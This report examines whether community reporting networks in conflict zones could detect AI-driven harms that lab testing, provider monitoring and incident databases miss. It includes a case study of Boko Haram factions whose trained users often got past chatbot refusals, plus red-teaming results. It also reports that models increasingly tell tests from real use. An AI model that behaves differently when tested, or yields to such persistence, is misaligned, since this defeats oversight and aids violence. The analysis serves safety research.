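# Using Local Knowledge to Detect and Anticipate AI Harms in Fragile and Conflict-Affected Settings

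## Fragile settings, early warning and the testing of AI

A community reporting network is a group of residents who regularly send observations to an organization that checks them and passes them on. In many places at war or close to it, such networks report early signs of violence, and mediators, aid agencies or peacekeepers use the reports to decide where to go. The same kind of network might also detect, or even anticipate, harms that artificial intelligence (AI) helps to cause, chiefly through misinformation and the targeting of people. Developers and governments already test AI systems in laboratories, companies monitor how customers use their products, and researchers collect cases in public incident databases. A network would be worth funding only if it found harms that these methods miss. Hardly anyone has built or tested one for AI, so most of the evidence comes from reporting on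 conflict, casualties and disease, and applies to AI only by analogy.

In an invented example, a village monitor receives a voice message on her phone from someone who sounds like the commander of the local militia, ordering every family of one ethnic group to leave by morning. Several hundred people have already heard it and some are packing. The monitor has listened to the commander many times, and the message includes a greeting that nobody in the district uses. The voice may come from a cloning program, a good mimic or the commander himself. She can report the wording, the odd greeting and the packing, but she can't easily settle attribution, which means establishing whether AI played a part in the harm and, if so, which system and which use or failure was involved.

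### The terms

A fragile setting is a place where conflict or weak institutions leave people with little protection when something goes wrong. The OECD's *States of Fragility 2025* (2025) similarly defines fragility as exposure to risk combined with too little capacity in a state, system or community to manage or absorb it. The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy states, rates 177 countries and territories on 56 indicators. According to its *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025), 43 of them face high fragility and 18 extreme fragility. About 2.1 billion people, a quarter of the world's population, live in those 61 places, and organised violence affected 27 of the 61 in 2023.

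A list of countries is only a rough guide to where people lack protection. Ukraine rates as medium to low in fragility despite three years of conventional warfare, because much of its state and society has held up. A country that is resilient overall can also contain fragile areas, as the Philippines does in Mindanao, where poverty and local violence are concentrated. A method that works in wartime Ukraine may fail in Sudan or Yemen because the institutions that support it are missing there.

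Conflict early warning means collecting and analysing signs of coming violence so that someone can act before it starts. Centralized evaluation means that an AI system's developer, a government institute or a contracted tester tests the system away from where it is used. The tester typically gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers by a fixed rule, which makes models easy to compare but leaves out most of the context of a message in a particular village.

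An AI-driven harm is one that an AI system caused, enabled or made worse, whether by failure or by misuse. The OECD defines a related term, "AI incident", as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm, according to the text reproduced by the law and technology blog beSpacific. These harms include injury, violations of human rights, disruption of critical infrastructure and damage to property or communities. If families flee at night because of a cloned voice and a child dies on the road, the death falls within the definition because indirect harm counts.

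Detecting such a harm is a different task from anticipating one. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes the same distinction, calling actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* describes a serious hazard as one that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or a disaster. The village monitor detects a harm when she reports that families have fled, and anticipates one when she reports, weeks before an election, that cloned voices of minor officials have begun to circulate in the next district.

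Warnings of future harm are harder to judge than reports of past harm. An investigator can check a report that people fled by looking for empty houses, but a warning that leads someone to prevent the harm will later look like a false alarm. The "could plausibly" standard is also so low that almost any convincing fake meets it, and a network that reported them all would overwhelm the people who read its reports.

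Targeting has two senses here. An army targets when it chooses whom or what to strike, and software may help by proposing people or buildings. People also become targets when someone singles them out for surveillance, harassment or attack, as when police run face recognition at a checkpoint or a militia's supporters circulate a faked recording of a journalist. Residents can observe different things in each case. After an air strike, they can describe the dead, the damage and what the building was for, but they have no access to the command post where any targeting software would be. The journalist, by contrast, can examine the faked recording itself on her own phone.

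### From distant analysts to local monitors

*Can Emerging Technologies Lead a Revival of Conflict Early Warning/Early Action?* (Panic, 2022) dates the beginnings of conflict early warning to the 1970s and 1980s and describes its success since then as variable. The best-known failure of early warning was in Rwanda, where Hutu extremists organised the killing of around 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days in 1994.

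On 11 January 1994, three months before the genocide in Rwanda began, the Canadian general commanding the UN peacekeepers there, Roméo Dallaire, sent a cable to UN headquarters in New York. It described an informant, a senior trainer in the Interahamwe militia, who said that the militia had trained 1,700 men and scattered them through the capital, Kigali, in groups of 40. The informant said he had been ordered to register every Tutsi in the city and suspected that the purpose was extermination. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He offered to lead the peacekeepers to a cache of at least 135 weapons if they protected his family. An independent inquiry that the United Nations commissioned in 1999 traced what happened to the warning.

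Dallaire meant to act within 36 hours, although he said he had reservations about the informant and did not rule out a trap. Headquarters noted "certain inconsistencies" and told the mission to do nothing for the moment, even about the request for protection. It then refused the operation as beyond the mission's mandate. Instead it had Dallaire and the UN's special representative take the information to President Habyarimana. They then confronted the people it accused, the leaders of the president's party, which had its own militia. The party's president seemed unnerved and, by one report, then ordered the weapons to be handed out faster.

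The informant was a militia insider, not part of a network of residents, so the parallel with community reporting is loose. Still, the case shaped much of the argument that followed. The inquiry attributed the fundamental failure to a lack of resources and political commitment. *The International Response to Conflict and Genocide* (Eriksson, Adelman and colleagues, 1996), an evaluation for a large group of donor governments and aid agencies, also found a failure of analysis. Several people held fragments of information that together would have let policy-makers conclude that genocide was possible, but nobody combined them. The evaluators thought the UN needed a unit, free of operational duties, to gather what human rights monitors, academics and its own agencies already knew and turn it into options for the Secretary-General. They saw this, rather than better statistics or formal models,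 as what the UN lacked. They also observed that decision-makers are less willing to hear about the worst case when no one has planned for it.

Being on the spot did not guarantee a correct reading either. After two politicians died in late February 1994, the mission in Kigali reported that it had no compelling evidence of an ethnic motive, and in early March Dallaire also discounted the idea. The mission's staff were foreigners some months into a posting, which is one reason the designers of later systems looked for lifelong residents.

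African regional organisations built some of the first of these systems. In 2002 the Intergovernmental Authority on Development, which groups the states of the Horn of Africa, set up the Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanism (CEWARN), which at first monitored cattle raids and other violence among herders along the borders. The Economic Community of West African States created a counterpart, ECOWARN, whose field monitors file regular situation reports. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, describes the wider change over three decades as a move from centralised forecasting for elites towards platforms that involve communities.

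In older early warning systems, people in the field sent facts to an analyst in a capital, who wrote for officials further away still. In newer ones, the people who notice the signs may also act on them, for instance by talking to both families to prevent a revenge killing. Rohwerder's *Conflict Early Warning and Early Response* reports that in successful programmes, local actors who knew the place responded to incidents quickly and tactfully, which built trust among everyone involved. In South Sudan, the civil society organisation CEPO runs such a system, and Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights' *First to Know* (2021) describes how CEPO extended its network to women's activists and transport companies. How to make a warning system "people-centred" in a war is still under discussion, and SPARC's *Ten ways to create people-centred early warning systems in conflicts* (2025) offers recommendations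 from six years of research on the question.

### Competing claims about local knowledge

Supporters of local networks hold that residents see signals others miss. HumAngle, a Nigerian news organisation, gives examples from its own reporting in *AI Cannot Protect What It Does Not Understand*: a weekly market stops, fishermen abandon parts of Lake Chad, parents keep children home from school weeks before an attack. When a cashless policy made large sums of naira hard to obtain, kidnappers began to demand ransom in CFA francs. People living with the kidnappers noticed the change, which conventional datasets rarely record. Monnier and colleagues agree that peace committees, women's groups, churches and local businesses are often best placed to recognise early signs.

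These examples were all chosen after the violence, which weakens them as evidence. Markets also close for floods and funerals, and without a count of the closures that were not followed by violence, no one can tell how good a signal a closed market is. HumAngle also has an interest in the matter, since it is proposing its own AI laboratory built on local reporting.

In the same article, HumAngle says its reporters have consistently found that automated moderation that works well in English often fails to detect incitement in Hausa, Kanuri or Igbo, because it misses local expressions and figures of speech. A resident who speaks Kanuri would catch many of these. But HumAngle also warns that synthetic audio and images are becoming very hard to tell from authentic ones. Growing up in a place does not teach anyone to tell them apart, so residents may be good at judging whether a message is false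 or dangerous even if they are poor at judging whether a machine made it.

The case for central testing rests on scale and consistency. A laboratory can give every new model the same thousands of prompts, score the responses in the same way and repeat the test after each update. A network of two hundred monitors covers two hundred places, and two monitors may describe the same recording differently. Machine analysis in conflict forecasting also has a reach that no village network can match. Panic reports that the firm Virtual Research Associates applied machine learning to ECOWARN's weekly reports from fifteen states from 2012 to 2020 and processed five million data points within thirty minutes. The European Commission has been testing a model that draws on about 7,000 news sources in 60 languages.

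But speed and reach don't show whether the forecasts came true, and the West African model relied on reports written by people in the field. Paige Arthur of New York University says that models that look for war damage in satellite images "really don't know where the destruction is" unless someone names an area of interest or trusted sources on the ground send reports. In conflict work, central analysis has depended on locally collected information at least as often as it has replaced it. AI testers, by contrast, can run laboratory tests without hearing from anyone in the places where people will use the system.

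Sceptics object that local reports are too unreliable to act on, or too dangerous to gather. In 1994, UN headquarters doubted the informant's reliability, and Dallaire had some doubts too. The warning proved accurate, but this does little to show that local reports are reliable in general, because nobody holds inquiries into warnings that came to nothing. Informing was also dangerous, and the informant asked for protection before he would show anyone the weapons. The Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights likewise puts the security of staff and monitors first in its account of the South Sudanese network, but it still argues for civilian-led monitoring. It cautions donors against treating such monitoring as a cheap alternative to teams of international experts. AI adds a further risk, because a monitor who mistakenly reports the commander's message as a fake has reported a real order from an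 armed man, who may find out who she is.

The remaining claim, that response is lacking, not information, separates the two too sharply. Monnier and colleagues argue that even robust early warning systems "rarely catalyse timely political action". They blame unclear mandates, a low tolerance for risk, preoccupation with crises already under way, and sometimes the absence of anyone able to respond fast. Money is also short. By the OECD's figures, funding for peace and conflict prevention in the 61 most fragile places is at its second-lowest level since 2004. But poor information can also hold back a response. Monnier and colleagues add that officials ask for more data and certainty before they will act, and that a system may detect violence without explaining its causes, which leaves officials unsure what to do. Eriksson and colleagues, though they stress political failure, thought that a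 clearer forecast might have brought a better response in Rwanda.

The amount of information needed to respond to an AI-driven harm depends on who is responding. The local radio station could broadcast a denial from the commander within the hour, knowing only that the message was false. The company behind a voice-cloning program could block the account that made the recording, or change the product, but only after someone had shown that its program was the source.

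## What AI tests, usage monitoring and incident databases miss

The maker of a voice-cloning program might learn of the commander's false order without any help from the village. Its testers may have tried similar requests before release, or its staff may notice that a customer has uploaded recordings of a militia leader. Otherwise, a journalist may write about the families who fled, and an incident database may pick up the article. A community reporting network adds something only where all three methods fail, so its value depends on how often that happens and for which kinds of harm.

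### Tests before release

Besides running fixed sets of tasks, developers have staff and outsiders red-team a model before its release, which means playing the adversary and trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Red-teamers are often specialists, in biology or cybercrime for instance, who can tell whether an answer would really help a criminal. The results are mostly scores, such as how often the model refused and whether it did better than the previous version. Testing can find a dangerous ability before anyone has used it, which a village network can't do because its members encounter a system only once it is in use.

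In mid-2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported counterterrorism nonprofit, published a test of this kind on leading models. According to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, it put thousands of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases to more than two dozen models, which refused outright 57% of the time. They declined about 80% of the prompts about explosives but a much smaller share of those about some other weapons. Such comparisons require a uniform test. However, the other 43% of responses were not all dangerous. An answer that falls short of a full refusal may be evasive or wrong, or may repeat information found in any library. A refusal rate also does not measure whether anyone was harmed.

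The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap": tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use than it used to be.

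Much of the gap would remain even if models behaved identically in both settings. A tester can measure how closely a cloned voice matches a commander's, but not whether families who hear it will start packing to leave. That depends on who forwarded the message, what the militia did last month and whether the local radio station is on the air. Testers also tend to use obviously harmful requests, while much harmful use consists of ordinary questions from people with violent plans.

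AI developers could close part of the gap themselves. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher whose study of the jihadist group Boko Haram is discussed below, wants developers to test their safeguards against organised groups that get coaching and persist after a refusal. A developer could hire a team to behave like that for a month, but it would still need outsiders to tell it that such groups exist and how they work.

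### Other languages and local testers

Many languages spoken in Africa's conflict areas, including Kanuri, are low-resource, meaning that they have little digital text or labelled data for training and testing AI. Marie Iradukunda, who studies AI governance at the ILINA Program, writes in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (2026) that models tend to be less safe in such languages and that safety mechanisms do not carry over to many of them. Developers teach models to decline harmful requests largely through examples, most of which are in English. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in another language well enough to answer it but fail to decline it. This risk is limited in languages the model barely knows, because its answers may be too garbled to help anyone.

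Deng and colleagues found in 2023 that when users asked in an ordinary way, language models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Developers have since replaced those models, so the ratio can't be applied to current ones. Newer figures have been slow to appear for most languages. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on language-model safety from 2020 to 2024 and concluded in 2025 that the research gap between English and other languages was growing, and that even widely used languages other than English got little attention.

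The most ambitious official attempt at a remedy is a joint testing exercise by an international network of government AI institutes, with results published in 2025 and 2026. Singapore's institute led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two models whose weights anyone can download, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. More than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to defeat the models' safeguards. Both human annotators and another language model judged the responses.

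The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated judge both varied with the language and the type of harm. The judge's uneven reliability is a problem for central testing, because a laboratory that uses one model to grade another's Hausa still needs a Hausa speaker to check the grades. The participants also called for translations that fit the local culture. A prompt written in English and translated into Kiswahili tests the model's Kiswahili, but it may describe a threat that nobody in Kenya faces. Kiswahili, the only language of African origin on the list, has tens of millions of speakers and a government institute that supports it, while Kanuri has nothing comparable.

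In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming challenge that drew more on local knowledge than a translated test does. More than 300 people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four models, writing in English and in their own languages. They came up with their own questions and knew, for example, which stereotypes about a region or a religion would be insulting at home. However, the challenge focused on bias, and probably few participants were thinking about nearby armed groups.

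A similar exercise in Maiduguri, the largest city in Nigeria's north-east, could show that a model will write incitement in Kanuri. That finding would be well worth having, and the exercise would probably cost less than a permanent network. But it would not show whether anyone around Lake Chad was circulating such incitement or whether people believed it.

### Monitoring by providers

After release, a provider can examine how customers use its system through their conversations and account records, such as payments and times of use. Automated classifiers flag some conversations, staff investigate a few, and the company may close an account. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system that gives a wider view of usage. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and labels each group, and analysts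 read about the groups without opening the conversations. The team applied the method to a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude.

Usage monitoring comes closer to real use than any other method of its scale. A provider could notice within days that requests for fake statements by election officials had tripled, well before a journalist heard of the first one. It can also link accounts that behave alike and close them without having to persuade anyone else.

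But a provider has no information about what happens after a customer copies the output and leaves. The villagers who hear the commander's cloned voice have no account with the cloning company and may never learn its name. The company has no record that they packed, or that one family had a road accident in the dark. This is a severe limitation for misinformation and targeting, because the people harmed are rarely the users. If someone runs a downloadable model on a private machine, the developer doesn't even have a record of the conversation.

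Investigators also have to understand what they read. Social media companies lack moderators who know African languages well enough to tell when a comment could count as terrorist content, according to ADF Magazine's *Defeating terrorist content online requires unified approach, experts say* (2025). Brenda Mwale, a researcher quoted in the article, adds that nobody has settled what "terrorist content" covers, which leads to wrong classifications. Chatbot providers may have better tools because their own models read many languages, but there is reason to doubt this because automated judges were weak in the institutes' joint test.

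OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on some of the misuse they have stopped, and they choose the cases. If a region never appears in these reports, outsiders can't easily know why. The company may have found nothing there, found something and kept quiet for legal or security reasons, or been unable to tell where its users were.

### Incident databases

Incident databases turn public reports of harm into records that people can search and compare. The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from the public and scans news sources, including African outlets and fact-checking services. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on press articles and uses AI to write its summaries and its reasons for classifying each case. These databases can cover any company's products, including those of companies that publish nothing about misuse, and they record harm to bystanders as readily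 as harm to customers. Researchers can use them to learn that a type of fraud seen in one country has appeared in another.

Few cases in the incident databases come from Africa. Iradukunda calculates that between February 2020 and July 2026, incidents from African countries averaged about 1.3% of the total in the OECD monitor and about 4.2% of the records in the AIID. The continent has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. Most of the African cases were information-related, such as deepfakes, scams and fraud.

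The databases depend on public reports, so they miss harms that never become public, and few organisations in Africa look for AI harms systematically. Iradukunda does not blame the databases for this. The commander's message illustrates how a case can go unrecorded. Someone has to notice the harm and then suspect AI, which is hard when software for detecting synthetic media often fails. A witness then has to tell someone who publishes, and the article has to appear in a source the database covers. If half of all cases survived each of these four steps, an invented figure, only one in sixteen would be recorded. If the village radio station broadcasts a denial in Kanuri and everyone goes home, there may be no article, except perhaps where a law obliges a company to report what happened.

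The same reasoning explains why information harms dominate the databases. Faked videos are made for the public, so a fact-checker in Lagos can find them online. The public has no similar way to come across a wrong entry on a watch list or software that helped choose a building to bomb. Iradukunda suggests that harms that are diffuse or occur inside less visible institutions are especially likely to go unreported. If so, the databases are a better guide to misinformation in fragile settings than to targeting, though they may not be a good guide to either.

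It is tempting to read 1.3% as a measure of the harm missed, but it can't serve as one. A region's share depends on how much harm happens there, on how much happens elsewhere and on the chance that a database records each. In symbols, if the region's share of records is *s*, then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (*p* × *A*) / (*q* × *B*)

where *A* is the number of harms in Africa and *B* the number in the rest of the world, while *p* and *q* are the chances that the database records a harm in each. Only the left side is known. If Africa really suffered 1.3% of the world's AI harms, the OECD monitor would have no African gap at all. If Africa suffered 10%, an African harm would be about one-eighth as likely to enter the monitor as a harm elsewhere. Nobody knows which of these is nearer the truth. People who rarely use AI products may suffer fewer harms from them, although they can still be the victims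 of somebody else's use.

The two databases' figures for Africa's share of cases also differ by a factor of three for the same years. They can't both be the true share of harm, and much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each database counts and where it gets its reports. Africa's share can even fall while African reporting improves, if a wave of lawsuits in the United States adds many American cases. Africa is also not the same as the world's fragile settings, because it includes stable countries and leaves out Yemen and Myanmar.

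To measure what incident databases miss, someone would have to count harms independently in a few places and check how many of them the databases had recorded. A community reporting network could supply that count if its reports were accurate enough.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

The three methods can be compared in one recent case, because an outside researcher later found out what had been going on. Boko Haram has fought an insurgency from north-eastern Nigeria since 2009. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement has two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State network, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

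On 10 July 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published Juelich's *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a study based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. HSToday reports its main findings. Members of both factions said they had used commercial chatbots before, during and after attacks, for help with weapons, planning and reviews of what had gone wrong. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Foreign jihadists trained selected ISWAP commanders in several sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one with about 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. Each faction set up specialist units to question the chatbots and turn the answers into advice for commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access.

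Until then, public evidence had pointed to much more limited use of AI. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, found limited data on AI use by armed groups in the region and cited ISWAP's use of AI to edit videos and written messages. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) explains that researchers had worked mainly from traces in online forums and Telegram groups, and that most experts thought such groups used AI largely for propaganda. Those traces mostly show what groups post, so researchers who relied on them could miss other uses of AI.

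The incident databases could record this use only after someone had published an account of it. The OECD monitor's entry, *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics*, is based on press coverage. Juelich's study came out about three years after the first training sessions, a delay that a faster database could not have shortened.

The entry also overstates Juelich's findings. Its machine-written text says that the chatbots "directly contributed to harm, including fatalities and successful attacks". Juelich's interviews support the claim that members used AI while preparing attacks, but she did not measure how much it improved the group's abilities or claim that any attack depended on it. A user who searched the database for deaths caused by AI would find this entry, although nobody has established that AI caused any of the deaths. The database also records years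 of use by two organisations as a single incident.

### How far to trust the former fighters

Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she told France 24 that it still took a lot of trust-building to get people to talk about AI. She interviewed each person twice on average, so she could return to a point and compare answers. Former members of the rival factions describe similar arrangements, even though the factions got their training through different contacts. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. Tech Against Terrorism infiltrated a forum where Islamic State supporters taught one another to use AI, according to Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), which reprints an Al Jazeera article. The forum is separate evidence of interest in the same tools, but this evidence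 comes from online supporters and doesn't confirm what happened in a camp in Nigeria.

There are also reasons to treat these accounts with caution. The interviewees had left the group and agreed to speak to a researcher, so they may differ from those who stayed or kept silent. A former commander may like to describe his unit as advanced, or may prefer to credit a machine for a weapon. Since the factions restricted access, some of the 27 interviewees probably repeated what others had told them. Their memories will also contain errors. The accounts cover use in 2023 and 2024 almost exclusively, and only one person could speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, which carries an AFP interview with Juelich. Publications disagree on when she did the interviews. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026,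 while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives mostly 2023 and 2024, which look more like the years the interviewees were describing.

Some of the testimony is clearly exaggerated. One former ISWAP commander said the group had received answers on everything, but other former members described refusals. The accounts are most trustworthy on things many people could witness, such as foreign trainers visiting and the factions setting aside people and equipment for AI, and least trustworthy on the effects of AI. Former members credited chatbots with stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller groups, but the fighters also had outside advisers and years of added experience, and interviews cannot separate these influences.

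General scepticism about the subject is also reasonable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites the view that much of what people say about terrorists and AI rests on imagined worst cases rather than on what groups have demonstrably done, and predicts that the effects will probably accumulate gradually. Juelich's interviews answer the objection about imagined cases, since they concern use that interviewees say they took part in or knew about. They are also compatible with gradual effects.

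### What the companies knew

Google disputed the findings. Its spokesman, Karl Ryan, told The New York Times that Google's specialists had examined the study and judged the chatbot's answers too vague to enable misuse. They may be right about the answers they considered, but an answer that a former fighter remembers from two years earlier is hard to grade. Aleke's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* reports that OpenAI said the group's actions violated its policies, and that Google and Anthropic said their models contained protections designed to refuse dangerous requests. Neither statement contradicts the former fighters, who agreed that the protections existed but said that trained users could still often get what they wanted.

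The companies' better argument is that they have replaced their models several times since 2024, and they generally say the newer ones have stronger safeguards. Juelich accepts that protections may have improved since the fighters left, and she did not test whether the group's methods would work today. Tech Against Terrorism's mid-2026 figure of 57% outright refusals suggests the problem has not gone away, but it can't show how a current model would treat this group.

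Juelich briefed Google and Anthropic before publication, but it is unclear from their reported replies whether they had already seen this use in their own records. HSToday mentions blocked accounts, so at least one provider's systems had probably reacted to something. But a company can block an account over one forbidden request without learning that the customer belongs to an armed group, let alone that the group has a training programme.

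Even careful monitoring might have missed the larger pattern. The factions used the products of six companies, so no single company would have had the whole record. Contacts outside Nigeria helped with accounts and subscriptions. Many of the questions were innocent in themselves. One was about a vehicle's performance, and was dangerous only because of the plan to attack a military base. An analyst could not have recognised the pattern from the outside without knowing who was asking.

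### What people nearby could have noticed

Iradukunda presents the Boko Haram study as an example of what better monitoring in Africa could contribute to safety everywhere, and calls for support for the local actors "best placed to detect harms as they occur", including researchers, journalists and civil society organisations. Her argument about the value of the information is sound, because people all over the world use the same chatbots. The study is weaker evidence for local networks, because a Cambridge specialist with years of contacts obtained the information from former insiders, without the involvement of a village network.

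A former JAS commander described a unit of 23 people working in a solar-powered room, according to Dominican Republic Post. Somebody must have sold or carried the panels. Residents near a camp might have noticed foreign visitors, or commanders arriving from several districts at once. After attacks, survivors could have reported that the assailants now came in smaller groups. Conflict early warning ordinarily collects observations like these, and some would have been useful to a garrison or an aid agency whatever the cause.

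None of them points to a chatbot. Most of the group's own fighters could not use the tools, and a farmer who went closer to find out what was on the laptops would have risked his life. A network might still have helped a specialist decide where to look and what to ask. A report that foreign trainers had come with computers, combined with a company's record of a suspicious account, would have been more informative than either alone. Someone trusted by both the company and the village would have had to combine them.

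## How a community reporting network works and how it can cover AI

To combine a village's observations with a company's records, an organisation would need reporters it trusts, a shared idea of what to look for, a way to receive reports, and staff who check them and know whom to call. Conflict early warning networks have had to build these, though not for AI.

Two of these networks are in South Sudan, where civil war broke out in December 2013. The peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground trains "embedded observers" in camps for displaced people at UN bases in Bentiu, Bor and Juba. CEPO's pilot with the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights began in spring 2019 and has operated mainly around Juba. Search for Common Ground has also spent more than a decade building networks of conflict reporters in northern Nigeria. ECOWARN, the West African system, is larger and more official.

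### Choosing reporters

An organiser can use crowdsourcing, which means accepting reports from anyone who chooses to send them, or crowdseeding, which means equipping known reporters in sampled places and asking them to report regularly. Crowdsourcing brings in news from places where the organiser has no reporters, but the organiser may not know the sender, who could be acting on a grudge. CEWARN, in the Horn of Africa, has added crowdsourced text messages to its field monitors' reports. The Voix des Kivus project tried crowdseeding in eastern Congo. With this method, a week without reported attacks is informative, because a regular reporter who mentions no attack probably knows of none. The South Sudanese and Nigerian networks also know their reporters, but found them largely through contacts, so nobody can say how typical the reporters' villages are.

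CEPO started with activists it already knew, then approached the managers of transport companies, whose vehicles travel up to 200 km from the towns. The Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights estimates that it took three to four months from first contact to useful cooperation. CEPO first met the managers as a group, but they would discuss details only in private and after weeks of regular visits. A few refused to take part without a substantial payment. Women's activists joined more readily, but much of their information came through one well-connected supporter, and they supplied less after she left her job. CEWARN did not pay its field monitors, and some struggled to carry on. It came to rely more on civil society groups.

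To detect AI-driven harms, an organiser would want to recruit some different people. A phone repairer, the owner of a charging stall or the administrator of a large messaging group may hear a suspicious recording hours before a village elder does. People who depend on food aid will be the first to notice if a new registration system starts turning families away.

### Agreeing on what to report

Official systems use long lists of indicators, and CEWARN's has 52. Bérard (2020), in *Reacting to Early Warning Data*, an evaluation for the American aid agency USAID, found that ECOWARN's country risk assessments used 55 and that field monitors entered data through drop-down menus. Fixed indicators let an analyst compare districts and notice when one departs from its usual level, but a monitor can't select something the menu doesn't list. The Ceasefire Centre adds that standard measures can miss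 the local context while looking so authoritative that marginalised people find them hard to challenge.

CEPO therefore asked its monitors to report whatever they thought worth reporting. This brought in reports of robberies and communal violence, which the official ceasefire monitors largely left out. But monitors have different thresholds for what to report, so a rise in reports may reflect more violence or just more worry.

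Search for Common Ground chose something in between, a short form that observers fill in each week. In one Nigerian state, its reporters identified a local warning sign that a general list would probably have missed. Herders were grazing cattle at night or leaving them with unsupervised youths, and the cattle trampled crops. Farmers who got no compensation took revenge. Smith's *Strengthening Early Warning Systems Through Community Evidence* reports that traditional leaders then negotiated compensation and banned both practices.

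An indicator for AI harms should likewise describe something a resident can observe, such as "a recording of a known person that people close to him doubt". That description stays true whether or not a laboratory later finds that the recording is fake. A monitor who has to tick a box for "deepfake" must instead draw a conclusion, and will often repeat what the neighbours think.

### Sending and checking reports

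Search for Common Ground gives its South Sudanese observers smartphones for their weekly forms. CEPO had to adapt to each monitor, since mobile coverage was unreliable and most people had no phone. Some transport managers distrusted phones, so a staff member visited them once a week. After a few months many of them were willing to call, and CEPO paid small stipends for the calls. It also contacted monitors who had nothing to report, because people who hear nothing from a network forget about it or lose interest.

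The monitor would have to telephone at once about the cloned order that has families packing by night, because a weekly form or visit would be too slow. But a call doesn't give staff the recording, and forwarded copies may lose details that a specialist needs, so someone should collect the original file later. An impostor could also use voice cloning to imitate a monitor on a call. Staff can reduce this risk by calling back on a number they already have.

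CEPO's staff check whether an account is consistent with itself and with what they know of the conflict, and whether politics or revenge might have motivated it. They look for reports from other monitors in the same area, and visit the site or find more witnesses only when the matter justifies the effort. They pass on urgent reports unless they have good reason for suspicion, and send any corrections afterwards. The Ceasefire Centre says it has "yet to encounter a single verifiably false report". This is the implementer's own claim, and it is weak because a false report that nobody could check would not count as verifiably false.

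Comparing monitors' reports works less well for synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. Five monitors who see smoke from a burning village from different places provide five separate observations. But if they all receive the same recording of a commander, their reports show that it is spreading and are no better evidence than a single report that he said those words. Staff should therefore ask each monitor how they know, and count everyone who relies on the same file as one source for its content.

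### Combining reports and passing them up

A single report may describe an isolated robbery or an armed group on the move, so CEPO's staff look for patterns as reports arrive. Its leaders take urgent reports directly to their contacts among UN peacekeepers and African regional bodies. Search for Common Ground combines its observers' forms into a monthly analysis for officials and international organisations. The observers also meet peace committees and community leaders, who can deal with some problems themselves. In Bor, the mayor and the commissioner joined these meetings and brought in by-laws against gang violence.

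Search for Common Ground's Nigerian system sorts problems by who can handle them. In each community, a response network meets regularly to agree on threats, and either asks a citizens' group to act or refers the case to the police, the army or another authority. Officials attend separate meetings for the local government area and the state, where people can ask them what they did about earlier referrals.

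In West Africa the layers were weakly connected. ECOWAS (2022), the regional bloc that owns ECOWARN, describes a monitoring centre at its headquarters, national mechanisms in member states and a formal partnership with the West Africa Network for Peacebuilding, which represents civil society. Bérard, whose team conducted interviews in spring 2019, found that the new national centres did not yet function and had no procedure for working with the field monitors. At headquarters, analysts worked separately from the mediation and peacekeeping departments, so their recommendations were hard to act on. Joint workshops had begun to help but were not yet routine.

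Bérard conducted 20 interviews with ECOWAS staff, the project's staff and donors, but none with the villagers the warnings were meant to protect. The network also had only 77 field monitors for fifteen countries, about five per country, which was too few to cover individual villages. It is still active. In February 2026, ECOWAS gathered its field monitors in Lomé, Togo, to review how they collect data (ECOWAS, 2026).

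Even when the reporting chain works, the official who receives a warning may ignore it. Peacekeepers in South Sudan took an interest in CEPO's reports of sexual violence, but CEPO struggled to find out what they did with them. Reports of AI-driven harm pose another problem because they need to go to two places. Someone who can calm the village needs the report immediately, while a technical specialist needs the evidence for an investigation that may take weeks. Few local organisations know anyone at a voice-cloning company. They can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, as Iradukunda urges, but that won't stop a rumour that is already spreading.

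### Evidence of results

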